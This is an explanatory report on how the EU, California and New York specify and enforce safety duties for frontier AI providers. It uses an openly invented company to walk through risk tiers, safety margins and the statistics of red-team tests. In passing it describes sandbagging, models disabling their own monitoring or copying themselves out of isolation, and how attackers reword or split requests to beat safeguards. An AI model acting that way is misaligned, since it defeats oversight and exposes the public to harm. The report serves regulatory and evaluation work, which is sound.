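# Safety assurance obligations for providers of generative AI: how they are specified and enforced

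## What is a safety assurance duty, and which providers owe one?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. A product such as a chatbot or an image generator runs on a model, a very large collection of numbers that a company adjusts during months of training until the program does well across a broad range of tasks. One model can draft a contract, fix a computer program and explain a laboratory procedure. Because many products can run on the same model, governments have begun to write rules for models as well as products.

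A safety assurance duty requires the company that makes a model to produce evidence that it has assessed the model's risks and kept them within stated limits. The evidence must be in a form that people outside the company can check.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. *Article 3* of the Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or commissions one, and offers it under their own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for more than private purposes. OpenAI is the provider of its GPT models, and a hospital that uses one of them to summarise patient notes is a deployer. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give this reason for placing duties on the model's maker: training fixes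 the model's capabilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and nobody can see them all from a single product. The hospital could test its assistant for years without learning whether the underlying model can help someone plan a cyberattack.

An American or Chinese company counts as a provider in the EU once it places a model on the market there. A company that modifies another company's model can also become a provider. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation that went into the original, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Models that a company never releases are a harder case, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that they are exempt from the Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No.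 53* (2025), or SB 53, largely avoids that question by attaching its duties to any "developer" who trains, or starts to train, a sufficiently large model.

A safety assurance duty applies whether or not anyone gets hurt, unlike liability law, under which somebody who has suffered harm sues and a court decides who pays. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes no safety framework has broken the law, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty even if the company's models have never harmed anybody.

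Rules on labelling AI content have a different purpose, which is to help people recognise synthetic video or text. Even a perfect label doesn't show whether the model that produced the content could help someone build a weapon. In the EU, these rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. The Commission issued guidelines on them in July 2026, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists separately from the guidelines for model providers.

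### Three ways to write the duty

A legislature can require specific measures, a specific result or a management process. Most of the rules for advanced models require a management process.

A rule that prescribes the means names what the company must install or do, as a building code does when it requires sprinklers. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to give employees an internal channel for reporting dangers anonymously. An inspector can check compliance quickly, but such a rule is only as good as the legislature's knowledge of what works, and for most risks from advanced models that knowledge is limited and soon out of date.

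Prescribing the result means naming the outcome and leaving the method to the company. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ban, effective from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people who did not consent. The ban, as the Commission summarizes it, specifies no technique, so a provider might filter the training data, train the model to refuse, screen its outputs, or do all of these. This approach suits harms that people can observe and count, but it works poorly for rare disasters. SB 53 is aimed at events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars of property, and a regulator who waits to observe such an event acts too late to prevent it. Schwab and colleagues found this weakness in the laws they mapped. Prohibitions in those laws target what people do with an AI system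 nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm.

A rule that prescribes a management process requires a company to identify its own risks and decide how to control them, then write down its plan and follow it. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, what it does when a model reaches them and how it uses outside assessors. The statute sets none of those thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for meeting the AI Act's duties, likewise sets out a cycle of identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable and reducing those that are not.

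The case for this form is reasonable because companies know their models better than any regulator does, and the methods keep changing. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code acknowledge that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". The drawback is that the company drafts much of the standard it must then meet, so a firm could comply fully with a lax framework. The words "comply with" in SB 53 allow an Attorney General to enforce a company's own published promises, but they do not require those promises to be demanding.

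### Two layers, and the lines between them

The EU and California both put light duties on a wider group of companies and heavier ones on the makers of the most capable models. They sort the companies mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The laws count these in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and state the totals as powers of ten.

The EU's lower layer covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many distinct tasks and serve as a component of many products. The Act's definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a working test of whether a model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model's actual range of abilities can override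 this test, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the compute threshold, and another 126 that might be.

Providers in this layer owe mostly information: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The duty to assess and reduce risk, which is safety assurance in the full sense, begins in the upper layer, with models that carry "systemic risk". The Act defines this as the risk of large-scale harm that comes with capabilities equal to or beyond those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The provider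 must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the two weeks can begin before training does.

California sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

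New York uses the same 10^26 figure, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the state legislature first separated large developers from the rest by compute and then by revenue.

### Working out where a model falls

For a standard language model, the Commission's guidelines give a formula that needs only two inputs:

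C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six comes from the work that each parameter does for each token: about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct it. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

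C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the EU's upper threshold and a little over a third of California's. The provider of this model would owe the EU's full set of duties and, on this model alone, nothing under SB 53. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would put the total between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25, still above the EU's threshold and below California's. To reach California's threshold with a model of the same size, the company would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

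The guidelines also allow a provider to estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation), the same model would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for twelve weeks.

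The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token, so it overstates the total for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. It also covers only the main training run, whereas both jurisdictions count later fine-tuning too. The EU counts the computation a company uses to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it later discards, but not the computation used to test the finished model.

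### Is compute the right thing to count?

The main objection to a compute threshold is that compute measures how much arithmetic a company used to train a model, while danger depends on what the model can do. The Commission concedes this, calling training compute an "imperfect proxy". Two of its examples look odd together, because a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the 10^23 threshold while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it. The smaller model exceeds it because its developer used about eleven times as much text.

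At the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the proxy can cover too many models or too few. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would owe the systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The threshold can also miss capable models made by distillation, in which a company trains a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission's counting rules exclude the compute used to train the large model, so the small model can fall below the threshold even if the large one far exceeded it.

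Defenders of the threshold reply that a company can calculate its compute before training, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define frontier AI purely by capability in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. That definition works for a survey of the field, but a company planning a model could only guess whether it would have to notify anyone.

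The EU's threshold is also only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider carries the burden of proof, cannot rely on its safeguards to make the case, and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model in the example might have a fair argument, because the standard rises as the most advanced models improve.

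The reply seems right as far as it goes, since compute is a decent way to decide whom a regulator should look at first but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. But this defence depends on the Commission using its power to correct the threshold, which it can do without new legislation. France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold by July 2025, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), but in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing it.

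California's revenue test also leaves a gap, because a company with a great deal of computing power but few sales owes only the lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller developers may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need further laws.

### The regimes and their legal force

A company can abandon a pledge. A code is a detailed rulebook that companies may choose to sign, sometimes to show that they obey a statute. The EU's Code works this way, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only formal European standards can do that, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. Statutes bind everyone within their scope, but they remain the exception. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions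 in twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States and China, and found that 22% were in binding law.

New York's statute has the latest effective date. The governor signed it in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Regime | Date of effect | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | August 2023 | Binding ministerial rules |
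| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul summit) | May 2024 | Pledge |
| EU: Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 (publication) | Code |
| EU: AI Act, chapter on general-purpose AI models | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Statute |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | September 2025 (in full) | Statute |
| California: SB 53 | January 2026 | Statute |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Statute |
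| New York: RAISE Act | January 2027 | Statute |

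## How does the European Union turn "assess and mitigate" into steps?

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", track and report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware. The full text, on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page, specifies no particular test or unacceptable level of risk, so a company could not tell from Article 55 alone when it had done enough.

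Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which supplies most of the missing detail. Its Safety and Security chapter divides the duty to assess and mitigate risks into ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A company that signs the chapter agrees to carry out its steps.

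An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates how the steps fit together. Its first model stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but its next, Larkfield 2, will exceed it. The example tracks the risk of cyber offence, meaning that the model could make large cyberattacks easier to carry out. Larkfield's tiers, scores and limits are made up, but the procedures and deadlines come from the Code.

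### Writing the rules before the model exists

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, its standing rules for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The framework sets out how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each level of risk requires, and who is responsible for what.

The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. Suppose Larkfield settles its computing budget on 1 February 2027 and so learns that Larkfield 2 will cross the threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 February. If it notifies the Commission on that day, it must approve the framework by 15 March. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

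Larkfield plans to start training in April and release the model in November, so it has to commit to limits before anyone knows how good the model will be at hacking. That makes it harder to choose limits to fit the result. Larkfield can still revise the framework, but it must log what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. It must also review the framework every 12 months once the model is on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or staff aren't following it.

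The company must also include a forecast in its framework. For each risk that has tiers (defined levels of capability that trigger safeguards), it estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on estimates made jointly with other companies, but the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Larkfield's first model reached Tier 1 for cyber offence, and the company expects to reach Tier 2 between July 2027 and March 2028. Such a forecast could easily be wrong, but it at least obliges the company to think about the next set of safeguards before it needs them.

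During development, the company runs lighter tests at "trigger points" chosen and justified in advance. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a widening of access. These tests can be automated, and they don't have to meet the standards that apply to the full evaluation before release. Larkfield tests at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the planned training run. Between the second and third tests, the model's success rate on a set of automated hacking exercises rises from 4% to 15%, so the company brings forward the detailed tests it had planned for September.

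### From a list of risks to an estimate

The full assessment must take place at least once before release. It begins with a list of risks, and four are always on it:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or cause such accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

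The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples it has to consider include major accidents, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and harm to animal welfare. It keeps the risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale.

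Companies have much more freedom with this second group. A provider could consider public mental health, conclude that the danger isn't specific to the most advanced models, and drop it. Larkfield must still include cyber offence, even if its engineers believe that the model is very bad at hacking.

For each risk on the list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In one of Larkfield's scenarios, criminals with little technical skill use the model to attack hospitals with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays.

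To analyse the risk, the company then gathers background information from incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and the performance of rival models. It tests its own model, using methods that must be at least state of the art. It works out how the model's abilities could lead to the harm, and estimates how probable and severe that harm is. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or a word such as "moderate".

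In the hospital scenario, the criminals must get into a network, spread through it, lock the files and collect the money. Larkfield's first model could write convincing emails to get them in, but it could not find its way through the network once inside. Larkfield therefore tests whether the new model can spread through a network without human help. In 200 attempts to take over simulated networks like those of a medium-sized company, the model succeeds 46 times (23%).

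The analysis continues after release, because users find abilities that testers missed. Among other things, the chapter requires companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules on security and disclosure.

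### Tiers and the safety margin

For the four risks that are always on the list, the company must define tiers in terms of what a model can do. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. For other risks, a company may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. Larkfield's tiers for cyber offence look like this:

| Tier | What the model can do | How Larkfield measures it | What Larkfield must then have in place |
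|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help an unskilled person run known attacks | Solves half of a set of beginners' exercises | Training to refuse harmful requests; checks on suspicious accounts |
| 2 | Take over an ordinary company network without human help | Succeeds in 30% of attempts on simulated networks | Filters on requests and answers; proof that the safeguards withstand attack |
| 3 | Take over a well-defended network, such as a power company's | Succeeds in 10% of attempts on a heavily defended simulation | Safeguards that Larkfield has yet to develop; no release without them |

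A score of 23% is below the Tier 2 threshold of 30%, but Larkfield, like every signatory, must also apply a safety margin. The margin must allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model, and the chance that people will get around the safeguards.

Larkfield's margin has two parts. With 200 attempts, the standard error of the score is about 3 percentage points, so the company adds two standard errors. It also knows that when outside experts tested its first model, they got about a quarter more successes out of it than its own staff had:

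23% + (2 × 3%) = 29%

29% × 1.25 ≈ 36%

The adjusted score is above 30%, so Larkfield treats the model as Tier 2. Without the margin, it would have released the model with only the Tier 1 safeguards.

The chapter gives no formula for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. Another company could defend a smaller allowance for its testers' shortcomings. An allowance of 3% or less, instead of Larkfield's 25%, would have kept this model in Tier 1.

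### Adding safeguards and trying again

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment, starting with identifying the risks.

The company chooses the safeguards. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs, or let only vetted users in at first. The safeguards must withstand people trying to break them and suit the way the company distributes the model. Filters on Larkfield's own servers don't help once the company has published the model's parameters, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters.

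Larkfield's framework allows the release of a Tier 2 model if skilled attackers, working against the safeguards, can get it to complete no more than 5% of the network attacks. The company doubles the measured rate before comparing it with that limit, to allow for jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) discovered later. In the first round, the attackers succeed in 18 of 200 attempts, or 9%. Doubling gives 18%, so Larkfield postpones the release.

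The engineers add a second filter and allow only vetted security firms to use the tools for running programs on other machines. In the next round, the attackers succeed in 4 of 200 attempts, which is 2%, or 4% after doubling.

Larkfield can now release the model through its own servers if the other risks and the overall risk are also acceptable. It sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains the decision and lists the conditions that would invalidate its reasoning, such as a widely shared jailbreak that defeats both filters. If Larkfield later wants to add a tool that would materially improve the model's hacking ability, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the tool.

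A company can take a shortcut if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. This applies if the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk), and nothing else suggests a material increase in risk. Larkfield could use the shortcut for a smaller, cheaper version of Larkfield 2, and would then not need outside evaluators for it. The reference model must have been through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. A model released before then can qualify without having gone through the process, provided that the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

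### Keeping the model from being stolen

Larkfield's filters would also be useless against a thief who copied the model. Signatories therefore have to set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to keep out. It must cover insiders and outside groups without government backing. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with good equipment but no existing access to the company.

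Government hackers are covered only as "other expected threat actors", so each company decides whether it expects them. That is a large gap, because foreign governments probably have the most to gain from stealing a leading model.

The required measures include encryption, a register of every device that holds a copy of an unreleased model, and background checks on staff who could access the parameters. At least every six months, the company must check which people and software have access. Because insider threats include the model itself, the company must also run models in isolated environments that they can't copy themselves out of. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

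These duties end when the company publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them. They don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. A thief would gain little from such a model. The exemption will cover more models as the freely downloadable ones improve.

### Who inside the company is responsible

Signatories must assign four responsibilities and describe the arrangement in the framework. The chapter offers a model structure, and a company that adopts it as appropriate to its risks is presumed to have met this requirement:

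| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model structure |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Ownership: managing the risks day to day | Executives who also run research or products |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance: checking that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

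At Larkfield, the head of research would own the cyber risk, because the research team creates it. The chief risk officer, who would have no product to ship in November, would supervise the assessment. The head of audit would tell the board whether the process could be trusted.

The board must make sure these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies also have to promote a "healthy risk culture". One suggested sign of this is that employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

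Applying this to real companies is evidently not straightforward. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets only this commitment and focuses on the division into four responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It adds a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

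### What a signature changes

The European Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations of its own and only helps providers meet those in the Act. Article 55 lets providers "rely on" an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that this Code is adequate for that purpose. But only a standard brings a legal presumption of conformity, so following the Code is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider could carry out every measure in the Code and still be held accountable if the Commission found that it had failed to mitigate a serious risk.

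A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 but must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

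So the Code has some influence even on companies that reject it, because the obvious way to defend a different method is to compare it with the Code's.

### Who has signed

In August 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus one company that had signed only one chapter.

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| The Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM and Cohere, along with Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
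| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| None of it | Meta, among others |

Fewer than 21 companies run the process that Larkfield went through, because the Safety and Security chapter is meant for makers of the most advanced models and is optional for signatories that neither have such a model nor plan one. xAI, which makes the Grok models, accepted the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it must show in some other way that it meets those duties.

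According to Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats, Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are also missing from the list.

Meta's absence from the Code matters more now than it did then. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Meta had released Muse Wonder, which the company said matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. The article also said that Meta's duties in Europe depend on whether it publishes the model's parameters. That is true of some documentation duties for ordinary general-purpose models, but the European Commission says that models with systemic risk get no open-source exemption. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says and Meta offers it in the EU, the company will almost certainly have to meet all the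 obligations in Article 55, and it will have to prove compliance without the Code.

### Do companies set their own limits?

Suppose a rival of Larkfield builds an identical model, runs the same 200 attempts and applies the same margin, but sets its Tier 2 line at 50%. The model's adjusted score of 36% leaves it in Tier 1, and the rival releases it without filters. Like Larkfield, the rival has followed the steps, and it explains in its framework that ordinary company networks aren't critical infrastructure and that most attacks on them do limited damage.

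Martino Lena (2026) argues more generally, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, that the Code obliges providers to justify their criteria, but they choose those criteria and have considerable say over what counts as an adequate justification. One example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the public document on that model's tests and safeguards. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but did not identify it in the card as a judgement about which kind of error is worse.

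Defenders of the Code can point to two constraints. A company must show how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, both in its framework and again when it releases a model. The framework itself must also be state of the art, which the glossary defines as going "beyond best practice", and best practice is whatever the providers of such models accept as working best. That gives the AI Office grounds to challenge Larkfield's rival. If several leading companies draw the line near 30%, a company that draws it at 50% would need to explain why. The AI Office can make that comparison because it receives every signatory's framework unredacted.

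This answer works better for choosing methods than for setting risk limits. Experts can say which way of testing a model is the most advanced, but they can't establish in the same way how much risk of a hospital shutdown the public should accept, and the chapter never defines "acceptable". Martino Lena's argument that better science will not settle such questions seems right. Because providers' own practice helps set the standard, it could also weaken if the leading companies all relaxed their limits at once.

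Different providers' evaluations can also be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from a research organisation, concludes that the current rules leave providers "considerable discretion". Their evaluations of biological risk differ greatly in methods, baselines and reporting formats. If the same is true of cyber risk, the AI Office might be unable to tell that the rival's 50% and Larkfield's 30% refer to the same thing.

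METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published a template framework drawn mainly from the chapter, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. This is only weak evidence against the Code, since METR added that the template might not fully comply with it. Still, a group that knows the subject well could follow the chapter's outline without believing that the result made the risks acceptable.

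None of these critics wants the Commission simply to write the limits itself. Martino Lena thinks the technology is changing too fast to expect fixed safety standards. Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies make value judgements, so that each company has to disclose its choices under the same headings. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological misuse, and a named response for each capability threshold. Either change would expose the gap between Larkfield and its rival but would not close it.

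### What the drafters thought was missing

The chairs and vice-chairs published a statement with the chapter in July 2025. They called it "the best framework of its kind in the world", but said it was also the product of difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and only one part of what the EU needed. They wanted regular reviews, such as every two years, and a way to make emergency changes in very rare cases. They asked for a reporting channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell the AI Office that a company's written justification isn't the real reason for a release. They also worried that the AI Office needed many more staff and had nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for enforcement.

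The Commission has since committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. A revised Code could include firmer limits, or at least the common formats that GovAI and Martino Lena want. But the Commission would have to invite the signatories to sign the new version, and any of them could decline.

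## When is a safety evaluation good enough to satisfy the duty?

Larkfield decided to release its model based on two tests of 200 attempts each. The model took control of 23% of the simulated networks it attacked, and skilled attackers got past its safeguards in 2% of their attempts. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model with up-to-date methods but sets no minimum for how much a test must be able to show. Either of Larkfield's figures could be far too low even if no one at the company was careless.

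### What the tests measure

Capability tests show whether a model can do something dangerous. A simpler version is a set of questions with known answers, for instance about laboratory methods. A more demanding version gives the model tools and a task, as Larkfield did with its networks.

Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The Code calls these tendencies propensities. Larkfield might put the model in charge of a simulated server where it can turn off its own monitoring, and see whether it does.

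In an attack on safeguards, often called red-teaming, people try to make the finished product do what its maker tried to prevent. Larkfield's 2% came from this kind of test.

In an uplift trial, researchers give some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, set everyone the same task and measure the difference in results, which is called the uplift. Governments worry that a model will help someone do harm they could not otherwise do. Uplift trials test this more directly than any other method, but they are slow and expensive.

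The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials. It requires open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Providers must attack any safeguard that the release decision depends on. They can skip an uplift trial if they can defend their other methods as appropriate and state of the art.

### What the Code requires of a test

Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, contains the detailed rules for the full assessment before release. An evaluation must have internal validity, meaning that the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test. It must also have external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the laboratory, and other people must be able to reproduce the evaluation.

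Much of the appendix concerns elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. Testers can give the model more computing time, better tools and better instructions, or train it further. They must also try to prevent sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

The Code requires testers, at a minimum, to get as much out of the model as the misusers in the company's own risk scenario could, and to test it in the way the company expects customers to use it. The misusers in Larkfield's hospital scenario are criminals with little technical skill, so Larkfield's testers need at least the tools and computing budget that such criminals could obtain. If the company plans to sell the model inside an agent that can run programs, it must also test the model with that ability.

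The weak point is that the provider writes the scenario. A company that imagines only clumsy criminals has less to match.

The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code suggests a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or experience designing a widely used test. The team needs enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to find software faults or refusals that artificially lower the score. Where appropriate, it must also get the model's internal data and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

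Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with the same kind of access, time and resources. They need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and sound information security. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

A provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer", or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that finds no one must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Twenty business days of searching and another 20 of testing come to eight weeks, so a provider that starts looking when training ends will probably have to postpone its release or argue that it looked early enough.

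### What a clean result can prove

Suppose attackers try Larkfield's safeguards 300 times and never get through. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the safeguards would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper limit here. For n independent attempts without a single failure of the safeguard, the upper limit p comes from:

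(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Attempts, all of them stopped | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Larkfield's attackers succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts, a rate of 2%. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 4.5% for that result. The company doubled the measured rate and compared that figure, 4%, with its release limit of 5%. If it had doubled the upper limit instead, it would have got 9% and could not have released the model. The model would have passed on that basis only if the attackers had succeeded no more than once.

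All of this assumes the attempts are independent, and they seldom are. If Larkfield's 300 attempts were 30 different attacks repeated ten times each, and every repeat gave the same result as the original, they would be about as informative as 30 attempts, and the upper limit would be near 10%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly failures can cluster. It tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants, and collected six answers to each question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times. The same five models averaged 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The higher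 observed figure suggests that the errors were concentrated in particular groups of questions, which a model failed repeatedly.

These were counting, reading and logic puzzles, and the researchers chose ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail. But if safeguards fail in a similar pattern, their average failure rate could be low even though they nearly always fail to block a few kinds of request.

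Attackers look for those requests. The formula treats every attempt as independent, with the same chance of success, but a person who meets a refusal rewords the request, splits it into harmless-looking parts or copies a trick from a forum. They learn from each failure, so their odds improve. Once a method works, they can reuse and publish it, and then thousands of attempts may succeed together. Even a person who learned nothing would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries against a safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

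Stopping 300 attacks in testing can't support a forecast of at most 10,000 failures in a million uses, because the users won't resemble the testers. The Code accounts for part of this problem by requiring tests "under adversarial pressure" and requiring providers to consider how likely their safeguards are to become less effective. The AI Office would probably learn more from the number of hours skilled attackers needed to find a reliable way past the safeguards than from a failure percentage.

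### Tests that miss what a model can do

A capability test can go wrong if testers stop it too soon. Models work through long tasks by producing text, measured in tokens, and many evaluations cut them off at a fixed budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of much larger budgets. The team, most of it at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models on five sets of difficult tasks, allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and letting the models submit repeated answers. It also drew on the institute's earlier cybersecurity tests.

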